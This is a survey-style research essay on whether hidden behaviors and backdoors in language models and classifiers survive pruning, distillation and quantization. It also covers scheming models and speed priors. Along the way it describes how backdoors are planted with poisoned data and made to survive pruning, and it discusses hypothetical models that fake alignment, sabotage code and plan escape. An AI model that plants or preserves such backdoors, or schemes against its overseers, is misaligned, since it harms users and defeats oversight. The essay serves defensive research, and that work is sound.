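# Do Hidden Model Behaviors Survive Pruning, Distillation and Quantization?

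## Hidden behaviors and the three ways of shrinking a model

A hidden behavior is something a neural network does only under conditions that ordinary testing does not include. Compression is any procedure that makes a trained network smaller or reduces the resources needed to run it, and people who run large language models on their own hardware often compress them first. If the original model has a hidden behavior, compression might remove it, leave it intact, transfer it to a smaller model, or bring out a behavior that the original never showed.

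Language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, provide a simple example of a hidden behavior. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch and added a few hundred doctored documents to the training text. According to Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the work, each doctored document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from the start of a normal document, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The trained models continued ordinary text normally but produced gibberish when the text ended in the marked word. A hundred doctored documents were too few to cause this, but 250 were enough at every size up to 13 billion parameters, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

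A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately trained or wrote into a model, and its trigger is the condition that sets it off. A trigger can be an ordinary feature of a prompt as well as a strange string. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released roughly 800 backdoored models whose triggers include the token "pls", a phrase stating the year (an idea from the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024), a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and a prompt about a certain famous person. One set of models, trained on phrases such as "POTUS Joe", reacted to "Joe Biden", a name absent from their training examples.

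Researchers usually plant such backdoors by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. To make a model drop its refusals, Hughes and colleagues pair harmful requests that contain the trigger with harmful answers. They pair the same requests without the trigger with refusals, so that the model learns to comply only when the trigger is present. They also mix in everyday instructions with everyday answers to keep the model competent. For comparison, they train a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. This model is a useful control for studies of compression. Compression changes every model a little, and compressing the clean model in the same way shows how much of the change is unrelated to the backdoor.

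Other methods aim to produce behaviors that work less like an on/off switch. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with behaviors such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained some on conversations that demonstrated the behavior and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

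A model can also acquire a hidden behavior that no attacker planted. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. The poisoned recipes were deliberate, but the data contained no examples of bad advice on other subjects when the sea was mentioned.

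Commercial models show milder versions of these hidden behaviors. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects many such cases, including this one, and traces similar failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to accidental patterns in that data.

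DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is a less clear case. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases at baseline and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike, a security company, does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on R1's responses. Because this behavior is a shift in an average rather than the clean switch from prose to gibberish, it is much harder to track through compression.

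Planted backdoors are convenient to study because the experimenter knows the trigger and can count how often it produces the behavior. Nobody knows all the conditions that set off an unplanned behavior, so it is unclear how far results from backdoors apply to such behaviors.

### Pruning

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and pruning sets some of them to zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.05, magnitude pruning that removes half the weights zeroes the two with the smallest absolute values, leaving 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0. If all four inputs equal 1, the neuron's output changes from 0.95 to 1.1.

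Size alone can mislead, since a small weight on a large input still contributes a lot. Wanda, a widely used method that Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra describe in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. If the four inputs have typical sizes of 1, 10, 1 and 2, the scores are 0.8, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1, so Wanda zeroes the weights 0.3 and −0.05 and keeps −0.1. Wanda measures the input sizes by running sample text through the model. If that text doesn't contain the trigger, the scores don't measure what a weight contributes when the trigger appears.

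Both examples are unstructured pruning, which sets scattered weights to zero without changing the network's shape. According to *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), this method needs special software, does not reliably increase speed and saves no memory. Structured pruning deletes whole parts (neurons, layers, or the attention heads that relate one token to the others), leaving a smaller network. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes a compromise in which weights are zeroed in a regular pattern that hardware can exploit, such as two in every four.

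The damage from pruning depends heavily on whether it removes whole layers or individual weights. Monjur and colleagues deleted one or two layers from two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed the direction of the signal least. This removed at most 7% of the weights but badly hurt scores on mathematics and science problems. Zeroing 10% or 20% of individual weights mostly left the scores about the same and sometimes raised them. A report that a backdoor "survived 20% pruning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the 20% was layers or individual weights.

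### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the classical training loss as

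loss = −Σ q(a) log π(a),

where q is the teacher's probability for token a, π is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. With natural logarithms the loss here is 0.986. It cannot fall below 0.802, a floor that the teacher's own uncertainty sets, and the difference of 0.184 (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student is from the teacher. A training step raises the student's score for the first token, whose probability is 0.3 too low, and lowers the scores for the other two, which are 0.2 and 0.1 too high. Should the student arrive at 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the difference shrinks to 0.023.

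This is called logit distillation, after the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and it requires access to those probabilities. Sequence distillation requires only text. The teacher writes a response, and the student learns to predict it token by token. If the teacher writes the first of the three tokens, the student learns to favor that token, and it learns about the 0.2 and the 0.1 only slowly, over many samples.

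In either case, the student may train on text that another model began, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and is then trained on the teacher's probabilities at each point in it. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's own solution no longer shows how to continue, but the teacher can still supply probabilities from that point. Strictly, "on-policy" refers only to which model wrote the text, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that the form of the teacher's feedback can vary. Matching full token probabilities is common.

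The distillation method matters a good deal for hidden behaviors. A well-hidden backdoor has no visible effect on prompts without the trigger, so a student trained only on the teacher's answers to such prompts sees no overt examples of the behavior. Logit distillation also exposes the student to the probabilities the teacher assigned to tokens it did not choose.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps the weights but stores each with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the basic method, round-to-nearest, in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*. This method divides each weight w by a scale s, rounds to the nearest whole number, adds an offset z, and clips the result to the available codes, which run from 0 to 2^b − 1 for b bits. The model then uses s × (code − z) as the weight.

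Two bits give four codes. If s is 0.4 and z is 1, the available values are −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Original weight | Code | Value after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −0.12 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.33 | 0 | −0.4 |

Real systems give each small group of neighboring weights its own scale, so that one large weight does not force a coarse grid on all the others.

Quantization rounds all weights within a given interval to the same value. For example, it might round any weight between 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.4. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) calculate this interval for each weight that quantization rounds. If the scales don't change, every full-precision (unquantized) model whose weights stay inside these intervals becomes the same quantized model. Two models that behave differently can therefore become identical after quantization,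 in which case quantization has changed the behavior of at least one of them.

More elaborate methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original. But a closer match on the sample doesn't reliably make the model better on other text. Zhao and colleagues took a small Llama model in 3-bit AWQ form and changed its weight codes, one layer at a time, to match the original outputs on the sample even more closely. In 413 of 560 cases, the model got worse at predicting other text from the same source. Their analysis suggests that the problem lies in input channels that stay near zero on the sample, where large weight errors have little effect until new text activates the channel. A trigger missing from the sample could activate such a channel, and nothing in the procedure determines whether the resulting error would weaken or strengthen the hidden behavior.

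### What each method carries over

Pruning and quantization edit the suspect model's own weights. Pruning sets some of them to zero, while quantization rounds them, moving each by at most half a grid step (clipping can move a few further). Distillation trains a different set of weights on the suspect model's outputs, so a behavior can reach a newly initialized student only through those outputs.

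A student can also start as a piece of the suspect model. When training a fresh student from scratch would cost too much, developers often prune the teacher and then distill the original into what is left. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) includes this pipeline among the methods it compares. DeepSeek made the smaller model that CrowdStrike tested differently, by training an existing model on R1's responses. Both kinds are called distilled models, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

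### Measuring what survives

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behavior appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway. Neither is much use alone. Among the backdoored models that De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, examined, one answered harmful requests 93.3% of the time with its trigger and 12.7% without; another managed 23.3% and 2.7%. An unmodified model stood at about 1%. The first backdoor is far more effective and also far easier to stumble upon. (A stricter check, selectivity, asks how much more often the exact trigger works than strings that resemble it.)

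Clean accuracy here means the share of ordinary tasks that the model gets right. Souly and colleagues instead use the term for the share of trigger-free outputs in which the behavior does not appear, which is one minus the false trigger rate. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for correct predictions on clean inputs, and this second sense guards against a common mistake.

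An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. A coding model has a trigger that makes it write working programs with a planted security hole. The attack counts as a success only if the program both works and has the hole. Someone compresses the model in two ways and gives each version 100 tasks with the trigger and 100 without.

| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs, no trigger (clean accuracy) | 80 | 76 | 10 |
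| Working programs, with trigger | 80 | 76 | 10 |
| Working programs with the hole (attack success) | 76 | 8 | 9 |

Attack success falls from 76% to under 10% in both versions. In version A, the backdoor is mostly gone. In version B, nine of the ten programs that still work contain the security hole, so the backdoor is nearly intact, but the model has lost most of its ability to write working programs.

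Pruning can cause losses on that scale. When Von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to zero half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Quantization to 4 bits with AWQ left the score at 73.3%. The pruned model kept about 84% of its original performance on knowledge tests, so a researcher who checked only those would have missed most of the damage. The clean test therefore has to draw on the same skill as the hidden behavior.

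For the gibberish backdoor, the attack success rate can instead overstate how well the backdoor survives. If compression damages a model so badly that it writes gibberish in response to every prompt, the attack success rate is 100%. Only the false trigger rate, which is also 100%, shows that the trigger no longer matters.

### Removal and suppression

A behavior is removed if the model would have to learn it again from scratch, and suppressed if it does not appear but returns after a small change to the model.

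A low attack success rate can mean that a backdoor is gone or only suppressed. Min and colleagues took image classifiers with backdoors, applied several published defenses until the triggers had almost no effect, and then retrained the models for five rounds on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The backdoors came back. After a defense that works by pruning, attack success recovered to about 82% on average, while clean models given the same retraining hardly picked up the backdoor. Of the treatments they first compared, only training on real triggered images with the correct labels kept attack success low after the retraining, and that requires the defender to know the trigger already. Min and colleagues then designed a defense that uses a reconstructed trigger and moves the weights further from those of the backdoored model, and it also kept attack success low. These were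 small classifiers, and the pruning was meant to remove backdoors rather than save space, so the figures do not transfer to compressed language models, but the same retraining test can be used on them.

A relearning test needs the clean model for comparison, because any network can learn a backdoor from enough examples. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned part of their training data with generators retrained without that data. The unlearned models relearned less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but all of them relearned more on photographs of faces.

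## The argument that compression removes unused behavior

There is a simple argument that compression should remove a hidden behavior for good. A backdoor does nothing for the user, compression throws away what the model can do without, and so the backdoor should be among the first things to go. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A hidden behavior uses weights, computation or probability that the useful behavior does not need.
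2. Compression discards what its reference data do not need.
3. The reference data do not exercise the hidden behavior, even in part.
4. What compression discards is gone, and compression adds nothing new.

Therefore the compressed model lacks the behavior. "Reference data" here means the text that determines what the compressed model keeps, which is the sample text for Wanda or AWQ and the training text for a student.

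### Premise 1: separate resources

A backdoored model's weights have to store whatever makes it differ from a clean model, and that difference doesn't help with any ordinary task. Large networks also have room to store it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that misbehavior can stay hidden in a network until one further training step brings it out, and that the amount hidden can grow in proportion to the network's spare parameters. In the paper's experiments, larger language models could hide more. The researchers built these models to hide misbehavior, so the results show how much a network can hide, not what usually happens in training.

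For a student model, the resource is probability. If a teacher gives a gibberish token a probability of 0.001 on an ordinary prompt, the student can drop that 0.001 and still answer the prompt well.

But the premise holds only if the difference is separable. Training might change every weight slightly, so that no weight serves the backdoor alone. Many hidden behaviors also rely mostly on abilities the model uses for ordinary tasks. A model that writes insecure code when it sees a trigger uses the same programming knowledge as one that writes secure code, plus the ability to recognize the trigger and switch to insecure code. Pruning experiments can test whether every cut deep enough to disable a backdoor harms ordinary performance about as much. If so, premise 1 would be false for that backdoor.

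### Premise 2: discarding what the data do not need

Wanda provides a strong case for this premise. If a neuron is active only when the trigger appears, its output on the sample text is zero. Every weight that multiplies this output then gets a score of zero, however large the weight is, and Wanda removes those weights first. A freshly initialized student provides an even stronger case, because it inherits none of the teacher's weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, raises the related idea that propensities a model never exercises in training may atrophy, since a network without the circuitry for them is simpler.

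The premise doesn't fit magnitude pruning or round-to-nearest quantization, which use no reference data and so discard idle weights only if those weights happen to be small. Methods that do use reference data stop at a set compression target. If 40% of the weights are idle on the sample and the method zeroes 20% of all weights, at least half of the idle weights remain. The conclusion requires compression to discard everything that is unused on the reference data, which is a much stronger claim than that it discards unused things first.

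Researchers can test this premise without a backdoor by checking whether the compressed model keeps a harmless skill that the sample text never requires, such as using a language missing from that text. If it does, premise 2 is false for that compression method at that strength.

The premise also applies to behavior that people want to keep. A sample without harmful requests does not exercise a model's refusals, so if the argument proved that compression removes a backdoor, it would also prove that compression removes refusals. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of methods that shorten a model's written reasoning, conjectures that distillation may partly overwrite safety training, because that training is stored in the parameters that compression modifies.

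### Premise 3: silence on ordinary data

It is easy to design a trigger that no reference text contains. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 possible five-token strings, so a sample of a few million tokens almost certainly won't include one chosen at random. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an essay on which kinds of program training favors, describes a more extreme case in which a hypothetical model behaves well unless it finds a factorization of RSA-2048, a published number designed to be extremely hard to factor. Training text could never set off the bad behavior because it would not contain the factors.

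The words "even in part" make the premise harder to satisfy. A model can react to a trigger only if something in it checks for the trigger, and that check may run on every input. Its early stages, which might recognize digits or a first name, may be active on ordinary text. The check never finds the trigger in reference data, so a student can match the teacher's outputs without having the check. Wanda, however, might well keep it, because its scores don't measure whether the check's result affects the output.

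Researchers have used distillation experiments to look for student models that acquire the behavior from text containing neither the full trigger nor the behavior. Such a student would show that ordinary-looking data can carry part of the behavior.

### Premise 4: gone, and nothing new

Pruning and quantization destroy information. A pruned network contains no record of a zeroed weight's original value, and storing a 16-bit weight in 4 bits reduces its possible codes from 65,536 to 16. A rounding rule also contains no information from which harmful behavior could be built.

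Still, losing information about individual weights may suppress a behavior without removing it. Bakman and colleagues built models that passed behavioral tests and then misbehaved after a single training step on harmless data, so a model's good behavior on tests is weak evidence that its weights contain no other behavior. If a compressed model relearned a backdoor much faster than a clean model compressed in the same way, the first half of premise 4 would be false.

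The second half of the argument has a different weakness, because rounding introduces errors that the original model did not have. Suppose one tiny network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 0.3, and another multiplies by 0.5 and then by 0.6. Both multiply by 0.3 overall, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. If every weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5, the first network multiplies by 0.5 overall and the second by 0.25. The proof by Bakman and colleagues applies the same idea to whole matrices. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged for any invertible matrix A, so an attacker can choose among equivalent versions according to how their weights will round. A behavior that appeared only in the compressed model would directly refute this half of the argument, and some attacks try to produce one.

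Even if all four premises are false, compression might still weaken deception, because deceptive behavior might be fragile. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. Adding a little random noise to the models' internal signals reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones, and compression also disturbs those signals. But the models chose the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first, and disturbing a model may shift its answers toward the more common choice whatever the subject. These models also had not been trained to deceive in response to a trigger, and such training could make deception much more stable.

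### Scheming and the cost of extra reasoning

The compression argument attracts interest partly because people worry about scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned during training to gain power later. Nobody plants this behavior, and the model has an incentive to hide it, so a method that removed it without first finding it would be very valuable.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether training might select against such models because they have to do more reasoning than others. He distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning. First, the model has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. Second, it has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it could now escape or take over, even though its developers may be setting traps. Third, if it chooses to start undermining its developers early, for instance by putting backdoors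 into code it writes, it has to plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith thinks the first kind may take little computation, at least for a sophisticated model. The second seems harder to him, and he compares it to deciding whether to attempt a coup now in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into attempting one. Early sabotage would take the most computation, but a model can scheme without it.

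To estimate how much the first kind might matter, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps (steps that must happen one after another) per input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten of these steps, and work on the task doesn't start until the decision is made, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. A scheming model might need fewer parameters in return, because its goal can be simpler to store. Carlsmith assumes that storing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. He doubts that so small a saving would outweigh the extra computation, but he calls the calculation "hazy", and a share of parameters can't be compared directly with a share of computation.

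Later calculations roughly support the figure of 10,000 steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. But a step in this count is a single operation, such as adding two numbers, and ten additions are far too few to reason about one's own training. If each step of the reasoning took a whole layer, ten would occupy 1% of Carlsmith's imaginary network and a quarter of a 40-layer one. The reasoning could therefore take up much more than 0.1% of the network's serial computation, unless the model does it in parallel with its work on the task, a possibility Carlsmith also raises.

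He calls these speed costs and contrasts them with complexity costs, which come from having more to store in the model's weights. He is not sure the distinction is right, because the extra reasoning may itself require extra machinery in the weights. A model could also save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it again for every input. The stored conclusion would take up parameters, turning a speed cost into a complexity cost. Training might even keep the conclusion and delete the goal that led to it, leaving a model that behaves well without an ulterior motive.

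Carlsmith's best guess is that training penalizes the extra computation scheming requires more than it rewards scheming's lower complexity. But he says both effects "could easily be in the noise" compared with factors like how much room a model gets for written reasoning or when its developers stop training. Effects this small matter only if training optimizes hard enough to penalize a model for wasting 0.1% of its computation.

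*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* is even more skeptical. Its author guesses that pressure to reason quickly does not matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, because that training leaves plenty of room for extra reasoning. The author proposes starting such a model's reasoning with a short scheming passage, then training the model about as much as R1-Zero with a mild penalty on length, and gives a 75% chance that the scheming would survive. The author is optimistic for other reasons, mainly that these models' reasoning stays close to the human text they were first trained on.

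### Speed priors

If ordinary training puts too little pressure on models to limit computation, developers could add more with a speed prior, a bias in training toward models that compute less. It has two main forms, both of which choose among models that perform equally well. The maximum form favors the model with the lowest limit on the computation available for any single input. The average-case form favors the model that uses the least computation on average over the training tasks.

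In a made-up example, an honest model spends 2, 5 and 10 units of computation on three tasks. A scheming model spends 3 extra units on each of the first two tasks but uses all 10 on the third task itself, so its totals are 5, 8 and 10. Both models have a maximum of 10, so a maximum speed prior favors neither. The honest model averages 5.7 units and the scheming model averages 7.7, so an average-case prior favors the honest model.

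Standard networks run the same number of layers on every input, so an average-case prior has little effect on them. To use one, developers would have to make the amount of computation variable, for example by letting a model answer from an earlier layer and rewarding it for doing so. A maximum prior is easier to build. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* recommends giving the model a small number of passes through the network and raising the number only until it performs well. The essay also describes a loophole, in which a model with a memory that lasts from one task to the next does its scheming once and spreads the computation over all later tasks.

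The essay quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who objects that a strong speed prior would hurt performance. As networks grow, their results on new data often get better, then worse, then better again, and the worst point is near the smallest size that fits the training data perfectly. A prior that selects the smallest such network would therefore select one near that worst point. Hubinger's objection treats a small network as a fast one. This is reasonable if speed means total computation, since larger networks do more arithmetic, but not if it means the number of serial steps. Most compression methods reduce a network's size without reducing that number.

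### Pressure on size and pressure on computation

The number of serial steps depends mainly on the number of layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how many a transformer, the standard design for language models, performs between reading its text and producing the next token:

steps ≈ L × (3 log₂ d + log₂ h + log₂ m + log₂ S + 8).

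Here L is the number of layers, d the width of the signal that passes between them, h the width of an attention head, m the number of neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, and S the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. They appear because a network can add numbers in pairs, so adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. For a model with 40 layers, d = 4,096, h = 128, m = 16,384 and S = 131,072, the bracket comes to 82 and the total to 3,280.

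| Change to the model | Serial steps per token |
|---|---|
| None | 3,280 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 3,280 |
| Half of the individual weights set to zero | 3,280 |
| Half of the feed-forward neurons deleted | 3,240 |
| Four layers deleted | 2,952 |
| Distillation into a 20-layer student of the same width | 1,640 |

The formula has no term for bits per weight or for zeros scattered among the weights, so a quantized model has as many serial steps available for scheming as the original. If a hidden behavior disappears after quantization, a shortage of steps is not the cause. Unstructured pruning could remove a few steps per layer at most, because a sum with half its terms missing needs one fewer round of addition. Only deleting layers or training a shallower student reduces serial computation substantially. Both also reduce the model's size, so an experiment would have to vary depth and size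 separately to find out which one mattered.

A shallower student may keep what its deeper teacher could work out. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the student might learn skills from the teacher that it could not have developed alone, and they ask companies to disclose when they distill from models with much greater serial depth.

Pressure to make a model smaller could even favor deception. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* compares an honest program with two deceptive ones. The first deceptive program stores only a simple goal and works out on every input that it should appear honest. It is smaller but slower than the honest program, so pressure on size favors it and pressure on speed counts against it. The second behaves honestly until a check such as the RSA-2048 one succeeds. It is slightly larger and slightly slower than the honest program, so both pressures count against it, but only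 barely. The comparison concerns which program training finds, so it applies more naturally to a student learning from scratch than to pruning or quantizing a finished network.

The speed argument and the compression argument also depend on different assumptions about the model. The speed argument applies to scheming because the model does the extra reasoning on ordinary training inputs, while the compression argument assumes that the hidden behavior is idle on ordinary inputs. Premise 3 fails for scheming that runs all the time, because it is active on the reference data. A dormant backdoor whose trigger check takes very little computation satisfies premise 3 much better, but it leaves a speed prior little to penalize. Results on such backdoors are therefore weak evidence about scheming, even when the compression method reduces the number of layers.

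Models that reason in writing can take many more serial steps, because each token they write feeds into the next pass through the network. Rounding or zeroing weights doesn't limit how many tokens they write, though a damaged model might write more or fewer. The methods in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* shorten this reasoning, so they come closer to a speed prior than quantization does. But *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* conjectures that cutting the reasoning short may also remove a model's chance to consider possible harm and revise its answer. Yuan and colleagues had models deliberate for between 1 and 64 sentences and found that they generally became more honest the longer they deliberated. A penalty on reasoning could therefore make deception more common in models like these, which were not scheming.

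## Pruning and whether backdoors sit in idle parts of the network

Pruning most directly tests the first premise, that a hidden behavior uses resources the useful behavior does not need. An experimenter can delete the parts of a network that contribute least on ordinary data and see whether the backdoor or the ordinary skill fails first. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses for language models, includes Wanda pruning as a defense and states the assumption behind it, that the backdoor's weights have low magnitude and low activation. The best evidence for that assumption comes from small image and speech classifiers.

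### Fine-Pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studied three backdoored networks. A face recognizer identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit recognizer labeled each digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign detector misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them.

Liu and colleagues ran clean inputs through each network and recorded the average activity of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then deleted these neurons one by one, least active first, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. The first neurons to go were idle on every kind of input, so nothing changed. Next came neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and attack success collapsed while accuracy held. Only after that did the pruning reach neurons that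 clean inputs used. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (Any misreading of a sign with a note counted as a success, which makes the last figure hard to bring down.)

This is good evidence for the first premise in these three networks. It is weaker evidence that compression would have removed the backdoors, because attack success dropped only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were pruned. Pruning half of that layer to save memory would have left all three backdoors working.

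### Backdoors in active neurons

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs also use. In Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack, the attacker removes the network's idle neurons before training in the backdoor. The attacker then restores the idle neurons as decoys, so a defender who prunes deletes those first.

Clean inputs and the backdoor can share neurons because a neuron's activation varies in strength. A neuron might respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to a clean input, or the trigger might suppress a neuron that clean inputs activate. Against this attack, pruning reduced the face recognizer's accuracy to below 23% before the backdoor failed. Lowering the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the earlier attack. The traffic-sign backdoor stayed effective even as pruning reduced accuracy.

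Liu and colleagues therefore added a second step, fine-tuning on clean data. They expected each step to remove backdoors that the other missed. Gradient descent barely changes the weights of neurons that are inactive on the training data, so fine-tuning alone leaves a backdoor in those neurons intact, but pruning deletes it. If the backdoor uses neurons that are also active on clean data, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning changes those neurons' weights. The table gives attack success under each defense.

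| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Combining pruning with fine-tuning worked well, lowering accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The explanation for why it works fits the traffic-sign results better than the face and speech results. Fine-tuning alone eliminated the ordinary face backdoor, which it should not have been able to do under that explanation. Perhaps changes in other layers altered the signals that reached the idle neurons. It is also unclear why adding pruning before fine-tuning lowered attack success from 52% to 0% in the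 pruning-aware speech network, if pruning removes only decoy neurons there.

Liu and colleagues also don't guarantee that their defense will stop later attacks. An attacker might find weights that fine-tuning on clean data never changes enough to remove the backdoor. The defense may also suppress backdoors rather than remove them, as in the pruned classifiers that Min and colleagues retrained.

Some backdoors survive pruning even though nobody designed them to. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, studied spiking neural networks, whose neurons add up their input over time and emit a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The inputs came from cameras that record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate, time-stamped event. The trigger changed only the timing of these events, for instance by squeezing a recording's events into a short burst.

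The attack was also clean-label, meaning the attacker altered only training recordings that already belonged to the target class and left their correct labels unchanged. On one dataset of handwritten digits, 59 altered recordings were enough for a 100% attack success rate.

Riaño and colleagues then pruned the last layer of spiking neurons before the output, starting with those that fired least on 2,000 clean samples and stopping once accuracy had fallen by 4 points. Nearly the same rule had worked in 2018. Across six combinations of dataset and network, attack success did not change in three and fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others. The two largest drops had standard errors of 14 and 27 points over three training runs, so they may be noise.

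They attribute the backdoor's survival to shared neurons. In their explanation, a network that learns the trigger from genuine members of a class uses the neurons that already recognize that class, so no separate idle group forms. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the survival itself. They pruned only one layer, so the backdoor might also have depended on earlier layers.

The experiment did not include fine-tuning, which Riaño and colleagues would expect to restore accuracy without removing a backdoor that pruning had failed to isolate. The 2018 results suggest otherwise, since pruning followed by fine-tuning eliminated two of the three backdoors that Liu and colleagues had deliberately put in shared neurons. Without a test, we can't assume that the backdoor in the spiking network would survive fine-tuning.

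### Pruning by weight size

Magnitude pruning ignores activity, so it removes a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on small weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) is partly about models built to misbehave only after they are pruned, but it includes an always-active backdoor as a control. That backdoor's attack success stayed high with 10%, 20% and 50% of the weights set to zero, in tests on image classification and on question answering with the language models RoBERTa and Phi-2.

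Much heavier pruning can destroy a network's accuracy on clean images before it removes the backdoor. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained backdoored image classifiers in rounds, zeroing the smallest fifth of the remaining weights each time. Both clean accuracy and the backdoor survived up to 90% sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). Beyond 99%, one network classified only 11.38% of clean images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, but the attack still succeeded 94.49% of the time. They conclude that backdoor features withstand pruning much better than ordinary ones.

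There are two reasons for caution. First, the training data in every round still contained poisoned images, so the pruning kept whatever helped with the trigger as well as whatever helped with clean images. The argument for compression assumes reference data without the trigger, so this experiment doesn't test it. Second, a classifier that put every image into the target class would score 10% on clean images and 100% on triggered ones. The pruned network didn't do this, since Chen and colleagues still needed to add a small patch to push images into the target class. But the patch was much smaller than the one the unpruned network required, as you would expect if the pruned network was already biased toward that class.

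### Refusal and sentiment backdoors in language models

Hughes and colleagues ran the broadest pruning test on language models, using their ToxScreen collection. They expected backdoors to be more fragile than general abilities because they thought a model learns general abilities from varied data and stores them redundantly along many pathways, while fine-tuning on a narrow set of poisoned examples creates a small circuit.

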